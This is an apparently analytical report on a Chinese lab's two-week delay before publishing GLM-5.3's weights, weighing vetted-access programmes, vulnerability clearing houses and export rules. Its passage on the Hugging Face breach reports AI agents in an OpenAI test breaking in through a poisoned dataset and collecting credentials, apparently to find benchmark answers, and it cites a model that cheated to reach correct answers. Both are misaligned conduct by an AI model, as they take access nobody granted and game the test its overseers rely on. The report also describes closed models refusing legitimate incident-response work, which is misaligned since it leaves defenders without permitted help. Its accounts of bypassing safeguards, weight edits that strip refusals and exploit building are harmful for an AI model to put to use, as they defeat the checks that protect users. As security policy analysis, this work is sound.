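Accounts of the two weeks differ on how restricted the model was. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's programming interface and subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Both are probably right, since KrASIA reports that only the most sensitive security functions were limited to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai doesn't seem to have published a list of those functions.

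So an attacker could probably have used GLM-5.3 from the first day for $18, though Z.ai's filters would have hindered them. Defenders without partner status had the same access, plus OpenVuln, a service Z.ai opened at launch that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

Z.ai apparently published the weights of the smaller model, Flash, during the waiting period for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash's weights were already out while the larger model's were still due. Flash has about 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and Z.ai released it under the MIT licence with no conditions on use. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, the model combined them into a working exploit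 with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. One success with expert help doesn't show what a typical attacker could do with Flash. But if Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3 to keep the ability to build exploits out of public hands for two weeks, publishing Flash first partly defeated that purpose.

The date of the main release is also uncertain. Z.ai gives 28 August, as promised. noze gives 25 August, perhaps because it relied on a date shown on Hugging Face. A release three days early would hardly affect the repair work, but it would shorten an already brief waiting period by a fifth.

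### What Z.ai hardened, and what a download keeps

Z.ai said it needed the time to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list the layers of protection it described at launch: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed them to let through bug-fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. Here is how each fares after a download:

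| Safeguard | On Z.ai's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Z.ai can block a request before it reaches the model | Only if the user adds a filter |
| Monitoring the model's work | Z.ai can stop a task halfway | Only if the user sets it up |
| Checking who the user is | Z.ai can reserve functions for verified users | None |
| Training the model to refuse | Backs up the other layers | Present at first, but the user can weaken it |

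Identity checks matter most for security work, because a tester hired by a bank and a criminal attacking the same bank may type identical requests. The only way to tell them apart is to know who they are, and a downloaded model includes no way to check who is using it.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and it seems to have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor, and Claude presumably had outside filters, which a downloaded model lacks. The comparison therefore reflects the two ways of releasing a model as much as the quality of Z.ai's training.

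Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights directly. Kumari reports that their version refused less and still did most ordinary tasks. This would be possible with almost any open-weight model, however carefully its developer had trained it, so longer hardening might have made this harder without preventing it.

It's hard to tell whether the two weeks improved anything. CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, so Z.ai had an obvious weakness to work on. But Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 only after the weights were out, with different methods. A fair comparison would need the same test on both the 14 August model and the published weights.

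GLM-5.3's licence is close to the MIT licence but still places one legal restriction on companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This condition might lead a large cloud company to filter requests, which would help because many people who use open-weight models rent them from a host. It doesn't apply to smaller hosts, and a criminal running a private copy can ignore it.

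Hosted safeguards are still worth strengthening because many users will stay on Z.ai's service, as a model with 753 billion parameters is too big for most people's computers. Fewer will probably do so as others adapt the model to run on cheaper machines. By 2 September, noze had counted 74,544 downloads of one family of compressed versions.

### Who decided, and by what test

Z.ai itself decided on the delay and its length, and announced both on launch day. No regulator appears to have required either. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models, but such regulation would not have given the administration a say over a release in Beijing. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

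Z.ai doesn't appear to have published a criterion for release, such as the share of harmful requests the model must refuse or the number of attack tasks it must fail after retraining. In the launch announcement, as noze quotes it, the company promised the weights "in two weeks after launch". With a fixed date, publication goes ahead unless somebody objects, and outsiders can't tell what result would have led Z.ai to object.

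The model card that Z.ai published with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed scores for coding and security skill, and even the settings Z.ai used to stop the model cheating, but no results of safety tests. Z.ai also writes in it that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", which would be a reason to publish such results. The assessments may have been thorough, but Z.ai has given nobody outside the company a way to check.

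*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter, tiered approach to release, in which developers open a model based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than precedent or commercial pressure. Safety is hard to demonstrate, however. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

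Zhang's own, more modest suggestion is that developers write down which attacker they have in mind before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be safe enough against a lone novice with a weekend but still seriously help a funded group with six months. Without such a description, a developer's statement that "we completed our security assessments" could refer to either attacker.

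### Two weeks against the repair work

On 14 August Z.ai was keeping secret 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws on its ledger, and the count was the same four days later. Nobody outside Z.ai and its partners seems to know how many of these flaws maintainers had fixed by 28 August. The front page of *披露账本* doesn't show which of the secret flaws have a fix.

Figures from elsewhere in the report process give a rough idea of what two weeks can achieve.

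| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Wait for GLM-5.3's weights | 14 days |
| Anthropic's average time to patch a serious flaw, probably counting only flaws with a patch | 14 days |
| curl's serious flaw of September, from report to release | 29 days |
| Median time to resolve a flaw on CISA's list of exploited ones | 43 days |
| Project Zero's deadline for a fix | 90 days |

A maintainer who started on 14 August and worked at Anthropic's average speed would have finished on the day the weights came out, and users would still have had to install the update. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day from Anthropic's dashboard. At that rate, they would patch about 45 of Z.ai's 2,383 flaws in two weeks, or about 2%. The two programmes cover different projects, so the real number could easily be several times higher, but most of the list would still be unfixed.

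Suppose a partner had used GLM-5.3 to find the flaw in Tarn and reported it on 14 August. If the volunteers worked as they did in the original story, they would publish the fix 54 days later, on 7 October, and the phone app's users would receive it on 2 December. Attackers would have had the weights for 40 days before the volunteers published the fix.

The two weeks look better than this for two reasons. Z.ai's partners had been scanning since GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the earliest reports could have been ten weeks old when the new weights arrived. Mozilla and Anthropic's business customers also repaired their own code much faster than volunteers did, so a company with paid developers that put its code through OpenVuln on 14 August could have made real progress by the 28th.

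But anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could already have found the flaws that partners found with it. The delay protected the code only against the abilities that GLM-5.3 adds. Z.ai's own scores suggest that these are mostly in exploiting flaws, since GLM-5.2 was already nearly as good at finding them.

If so, scanning for new flaws was perhaps not the best use of the time. A model that is better at building exploits is most dangerous for flaws that already have a public fix which many users haven't installed. Defenders could have spent the fortnight installing overdue updates, which requires no access to GLM-5.3, only a warning that it was coming. The launch announcement gave that warning, but the median of 43 days on CISA's list suggests that many organisations couldn't have acted on it in time.

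Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview 143 days before the date Z.ai set for publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building exploits. This head start was ten times as long as Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights, but it didn't help defenders whom Anthropic hadn't chosen.

### What other developers did before publishing

OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for the release of gpt-oss in 2025 and published more about its preparations. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

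OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with the weights, skilled staff and plenty of computing power. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles that require breaking into a system set up for the purpose. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of the "High" risk level in the company's published framework. An internal safety group reviewed the results before the release.

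OpenAI had therefore written down its threshold in advance, and it tested what the model could do after someone modified it. Testing only the model as released would have missed that. The same method would suit Z.ai especially well, because GLM-5.3's gains came from further training.

The method has limits. OpenAI tested what it thought a capable attacker could do with the training techniques of 2025, but people with better techniques will also be able to use the published weights. OpenAI also judged its own test, though it did report an unfavourable result in biology. Zhang recounts that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on one test, and that the researchers concluded the release could add new biological risks.

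Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through a different check, a preliminary assessment that the British and American institutes published before the weights were due. Defenders could therefore read roughly how strong the model was before anyone could download it. Moonshot probably didn't present the wait as a safety measure. In August Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying a release of weights on safety grounds.

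GLM-5.3 had no such assessment in time. CAISI published its findings on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. It had finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered Irregular's later report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October. A two-week wait is shorter than CAISI took to assess either GLM model, so outside testers would need access before the launch, or a longer wait, to finish before the weights are published. They can also publish an incomplete assessment, as happened with Kimi K3.

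| Model | Known checks before publication | Was there a security reason for delay? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI's worst-case training and tests | Yes |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary tests by two government institutes | Apparently not |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Unclear | No delay announced, as far as is known |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai's own assessments, results unpublished | Yes |
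| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, four days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It's unclear whether outside defenders had access to Muse Glimmer before its release. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and put off releasing the weights. A developer may delay the weights for ordinary reasons, such as finding bugs or selling access while nobody else can host the model, so such a delay is weak evidence of caution.

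### Security measure or publicity

Z.ai's two-week delay could be worthwhile even if maintainers didn't fix all 2,383 flaws in that time. It let the company strengthen the filters on its service before the publicity brought new users, and it gave security teams time to learn what the model does before attackers had a version without filters. Most users could use the hosted model meanwhile, so the delay caused them little inconvenience. Wagner thought it showed that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing open-weight risks. A first delay, even a short one, also makes it easier for people to ask for a longer one next time.

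The low cost also supports the sceptical reading. For two weeks Z.ai was the only company that could sell access to GLM-5.3. It announced the delay on the same day as its benchmark scores, its ledger and Open Source Shield, and a model sounds impressive when its developer calls it too capable to release immediately. Z.ai had also set the date before finishing the assessments it gave as the reason for waiting. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells closed models, but Z.ai doesn't seem to have answered with test results, and it released the weights on schedule or early. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on launch day, but this is very weak evidence about motive, since investors may have expected a stronger model.

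Z.ai may well have wanted both publicity and caution. The evidence leans towards a small security benefit, mostly for Z.ai's own service and for companies that could fix their code quickly. Two weeks was too short to help volunteer projects much.

Z.ai could settle much of this by adding three dates to each ledger entry: when a team found the flaw, when the maintainer received the report and when a fix came out. Outsiders could then count the repairs between 14 and 28 August and compare them with the fortnight before. They could also scan the old code with GLM-5.2 to see which of the flaws only GLM-5.3 finds. If there are few, the delay could have kept few undiscovered flaws from attackers.

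The safeguards need a separate test that gives the same harmful requests to the model from before the delay and to the published weights. Z.ai has the earlier version and could run the test in an afternoon or give that version to CAISI. A large improvement would show that the fortnight's work changed what people downloaded.

Only another release could provide evidence of how Z.ai decides whether to publish weights. If the company published a threshold before testing its next model, then withheld the weights because the model crossed it, that would be hard to explain as publicity. The closest example so far is OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss, though OpenAI found no reason in later tests to withhold the model.

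## Who chooses the early defenders, and by what rules

Z.ai could limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions to chosen partners for only two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest security models, so they can restrict access for as long as they like. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and the US companies' approach permanent. All three companies write their own rules and decide who meets them.

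### The developers' programmes

| | Z.ai's partnership programme | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Organisations in AI, security, research and technology | Organisations that Anthropic vets | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over |
| Check on identity and purpose | Verification, details unclear | Details unclear | Identity, intended use, risk, and benefit to wider security |
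| What members may do | Use GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions | Defensive work with Mythos 5 | Test systems they own or have permission to test |
| Monitoring | Yes, on Z.ai's service | Unclear | Yes |
| Duty to share findings | None known | Unclear | None known |
| What ends the arrangement | Publication of the weights, for the model itself | Anthropic's decision or a government order | OpenAI's decision or a government order |

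Z.ai took applications through an online form. According to *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a copy of the form that a user posted on Hugging Face, Z.ai welcomed organisations. This may exclude small volunteer projects, such as an image-processing library maintained by two people. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai promised to add partners later "through a consistent and responsible process", but Z.ai doesn't seem to have described that process.

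Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block potentially harmful security work. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners can use it. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a maintainer outside the programme asks Fable to look for flaws, Anthropic's service may pass the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

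OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) prohibits even approved users from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI launched the larger Daybreak programme in May and split it into two tiers on 10 August.

Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, gives them the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the outside filters. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login:

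| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore gives almost no extra help with building exploits. It is meant for finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches, which is most of what Tarn's volunteers need. In another OpenAI test, which scored how well models found and reported flaws, Red's model did slightly worse than Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

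When deciding whether to approve an applicant for Daybreak, OpenAI weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Since September individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary members resell access or pass it on to their own customers. Security companies in a separate partner scheme, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture, may build the models into products and services. They keep control of the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists logging, agreed limits on testing and human oversight as possible conditions.

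The identity check for Blue hasn't always been demanding. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur interested in security as a hobby, told Fernholz that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He asked Sol to search some code in which he had once found a flaw for others as bad or worse. Two hours later he had one that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian project, which fixed it. A stricter check might have kept him out. But a criminal might also have passed this one, and OpenAI's published conditions don't appear to require members to report the flaws they find.

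OpenAI tightened the rules as it expanded the programme. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to Red customers, with further identity checks and closer monitoring of high-risk requests, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI also monitors the model itself for rule-breaking. A week later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) described two additions, both for work that has delayed maintainers. Red Team, in early access, tests web applications, confirms reported flaws and checks whether a patch blocks the attack. Defense Factory prepares patches, which engineers review before using them.

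Google has published less about its rules. In April 2025 it offered selected organisations, professionals and charities free access to Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, for research. Applicants filled in a form. It is unclear how Google chooses users for its newer restricted security models, or what it requires of them.

### Athena and other clearing houses

Access to a model helps a defender find flaws, while a clearing house collects flaws from many defenders and distributes fixes, usually to its members first. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened copies of open-source software, launched one called Athena on 15 June 2026. Its members include JPMorganChase, BNY, Cisco and Cloudflare, and some of them use Glasswing or Daybreak to search for flaws.

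Suppose that a bank in Athena had found Tarn's flaw. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes what would happen next:

1. The bank submits the flaw through an encrypted portal. Chainguard checks for duplicates, traces when the mistake entered the code and looks for an existing fix.
2. Chainguard builds a repaired private copy of Tarn, which members can install for 30 days before disclosure.
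3. Network and security companies receive the details and write rules to block attacks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, could stop doctored pictures from reaching the web shop, even if the shop's owner had never heard of Athena.
4. Chainguard publishes a record of the flaw, and security companies warn customers who still have the old version.
5. Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative for getting fixes into public projects, takes the repair to Tarn's volunteers.

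The volunteers would receive a finished patch, which would spare them much of the seven weeks they spent writing one. It is less clear when they would hear about the flaw, because Chainguard lists the handover last but also describes work towards it during the embargo. The blocking rules might not protect the phone app, since its users can open pictures that never pass through a member's network.

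Athena was slow to start publishing. At launch its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, promised the first disclosures "in about a month", according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Chainguard says they began on 28 September, 15 weeks after the launch. If members received the 2,000 patches announced in June immediately, they had some for more than three times the stated 30 days. Chainguard now counts 21,175 "validated zero days", a figure that nobody outside the coalition can check.

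IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run a similar business called Lightwell. It adapts fixes to old software versions that large companies still use, and sells them by annual subscription. One service was open only to financial firms at launch. Red Hat has promised to offer its fixes to the original projects too.

### OpenUK's objection

OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, has criticised this arrangement. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, argues that organisations that can pay now get repairs to shared software first, and that public projects depend on commercial schemes for what comes afterwards. Developers limit who can use the best models to find flaws, and clearing houses limit who gets the fixes early.

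The companies reply that attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, so a private head start means fewer people are exposed on the day the fix becomes public. Saini accepts that this reasoning is "not obviously wrong".

The reply is a good argument for protecting people before publication, but a weaker one for charging them. Athena's blocking rules already protect some outsiders for free. A private fix, like a public one, also reveals the flaw to anyone who can compare it with the public version, so the case for secrecy weakens as membership grows. The companies' best defence of charging is that someone has to pay for the repairs. Subscriptions fund work that Tarn's volunteers would otherwise do in their evenings.

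Saini asks for two figures that no vendor was publishing: the time between members receiving a fix and the public project receiving it, and the share of findings whose fixes the project accepts. OpenAI has since published something close to the second for Patch the Planet, a programme in which experts from Trail of Bits check findings and test patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues and 661 patches across 65 projects. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, equal to 24% of the issues and twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that had a known patch in November. The comparison is rough, because some of OpenAI's issues may never have reached a maintainer. The delay between members and the public project matters more to Saini's objection, and Athena could calculate it from its own records.

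### Small projects and poorer countries

Even an approved defender may not be able to afford much searching. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money to find several exploitable flaws. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel found 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, charities, open-source maintainers and operators of essential services. Tarn's volunteers could register, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering guarantees neither money nor access. Patch the Planet would suit them better because it provides people to do the checking, but it had reached only 65 projects.

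Access is also uneven among governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, the French, German and Polish agencies, and a Ukrainian ministry among the company's users. The announcement is about NATO and its allies, so OpenAI may also work with other governments. But judging applicants by what they can do for wider security probably favours large, established teams over a three-person national response team.

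How much poorer countries lose by being left out of early access depends on the software. A Kenyan hospital that runs Linux benefits when a German agency finds a Linux flaw, because the fix is free to everyone, though the hospital may install it late. Nobody in Germany is likely to scan Kenya's own tax or health-records systems, so Kenya needs a capable model of its own to find flaws in those.

### Members and their competitors

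Large security companies gain a commercial advantage from these programmes. Cisco and CrowdStrike can sell services that use OpenAI's restricted models, while a small rival needs OpenAI's approval first. Banks in Athena can repair their systems weeks before banks outside it. A member may also learn that a competitor's product contains a component with an unfixed flaw, which could help the member win sales.

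Athena gives members anonymised, combined information about one another's submissions, which hides who found a flaw but not which software contains it. A rule against using embargoed information for sales would help if members faced a penalty for breaking it. Developers could also publish their criteria and the number of applicants they turn down. None of the three appears to do this, so it's hard to tell whether small firms are rejected or don't apply.

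### Leaks and stolen accounts

Suppose each organisation that learns of a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it during an embargo. Tarn's maintainers told two organisations, the Linux distributor and the web host, so the combined risk would be about 2%. Chainguard lists 28 organisations in Athena, and if all of them knew, the risk would be about 25%. The 1% is invented, and a bank's security team may well be more careful. A central store of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, which is why security specialists objected to the EU's reporting rules.

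Access to the models can also leak. A criminal who steals a Red member's password gets a model that completes 95% of advanced requests, so requiring hardware keys is sensible. OpenAI's partner companies don't give their customers access to the model, which leaves fewer accounts to steal. Neither measure stops a member's employee from misusing the access, so the remaining safeguards are monitoring and the threat of losing the account.

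### Developers as judges

OpenAI decides who qualifies and which requests are too dangerous, and it judges how well its own model follows the rules. Justicz thought that OpenAI had recently weakened Blue's ability to find flaws. The company may have had good reasons, but members can't tell whether the model has changed or they have just been unlucky. Other professionals complained to Fernholz that the restrictions hold them back while criminals use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

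OpenAI's record is also mixed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an OpenAI test, so checking members' identities would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of the incident.

Outsiders have checked some of the results. In a joint report, ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, described a review that used several developers' models to examine 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% as genuine. This supports the claim that the models are useful to skilled public agencies, but doesn't show whether OpenAI picks the right members.

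Anthropic has proposed a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. These companies also sell or host models, so they have a reason to prefer low scores. But outsiders can check the first score by trying the same request on other models, and that comparison became the main point of dispute in June.

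### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners. Three days later it received an export-control order from the US government barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer's access to both.

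Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the test if they had Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so a foreign attacker could have downloaded it and kept doing what the order stopped them doing with Fable.

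| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Chosen Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government approves some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the order | Government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Public again | Restored, after talks about access for other partners |

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests from ordinary developers more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose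 the order.

OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

The government's worry that foreign armies and intelligence agencies might use the models was a serious one. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through an open legal process based on technical facts. But the order was a poor fit for the danger that prompted it. It took Mythos away from everyone, including the vetted defenders, although the report concerned Fable. According to GovCon Wire, US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got it back first. A foreign partner halfway through scanning its systems had no date for resuming.

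No government can cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This protects both foreign defenders and attackers from losing the tool overnight.

### Public rules on publishing weights

The EU AI Act allows companies to publish model weights but places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, including against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 exceeds the threshold. Its licence may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because large companies need Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially.

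The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must treat cyberattacks as one of four specified systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk they accept, and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office. Their safeguards must take account of how they release a model, and must withstand retraining. Open-weight developers would find the retraining requirement very hard to meet, since Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer appears to have signed, though the Act still binds those that offer models in the EU.

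Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but that would not remove copies on people's own machines. The rules are therefore useful mainly before a model is published, but the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval for publication.

American federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access, provide staff to help them, and take part in a clearing house for software flaws that the order set up among federal agencies. After what happened in June, a company may not feel entirely free to decline. The framework could work for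 an American open-weight developer, because the tests would come before the release, but Z.ai has no obligation to take part.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving US laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The Institute hopes these models would draw users away from Chinese ones, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

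An independent evaluator who could block a release would be a stricter check than anything Z.ai faced in August. The pass mark would be hard to choose, because the models have to be good enough to compete with GLM-5.3 and safe enough to publish, and the Institute admits that the range between the two is narrow. If an evaluator judged American models by how much risk they add beyond that of models people can already download, each strong Chinese release would make the next American one easier to approve.

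## Defenders running open-weight models on their own machines

A defender who runs a downloaded model does not risk losing it overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the US order that caused this, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, complained of a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". A downloaded copy also stays the same, so an investigator can repeat an analysis with it months later, whereas a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

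Defenders have two other reasons to run a model themselves. Closed models often refuse work that resembles an attack, and investigating a break-in usually does. The evidence may also be too sensitive to send to another company. If criminals had used Tarn's flaw against the web shop during the 11 days before it updated, the shop's logs could contain the attackers' commands, customers' names and passwords that still worked.

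### The Hugging Face investigation

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing hub, between 9 and 13 July 2026. The agents got in through a malicious dataset and collected credentials. Hugging Face's summary, in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), suggests they were looking for the answers to a benchmark.

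The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team needed to know quickly which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched. At a minute per event, one analyst would need about seven 40-hour weeks to read the whole log. Investigators normally filter and group events first, which takes less time, but Hugging Face still thought the job would usually take days.

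The team first sent the material to closed models through their developers' commercial services. The material included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder had used to control machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its disclosure on 16 July did not name the models, but its longer report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", which implies they did some of it.

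The team then ran GLM-5.2, which was about a month old, on its own machines. Agents built on the model went through the full log and reconstructed a timeline of the attack. They listed the credentials the intruder had touched and extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names or network addresses that a defender can search for on other machines. They also separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems. Another system using language models had raised the alarm, but the company does not say which model it used.

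This is probably the best-documented case of a defender switching to an open-weight model in an emergency, but Hugging Face is the only source for how well it worked. The company doesn't appear to have published how many mistakes its staff corrected, or to have compared GLM-5.2's results with an analyst's. It also earns its money from open AI models. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has spoken out against US restrictions on them.

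Even with the log, Hugging Face did not know on 16 July which model had attacked it or whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role in the attack five days later.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Delangue went further, telling Forlini that during an attack a defender cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get the defender's account flagged. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns teams not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. A team can check this with little effort by running the log of an old attack through them.

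### Refusals of defensive work

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive security tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the security benchmark on it.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, covering activities such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit without mentioning a crime. CAISI ran the model without outside filters, as a defender with a downloaded copy probably would.

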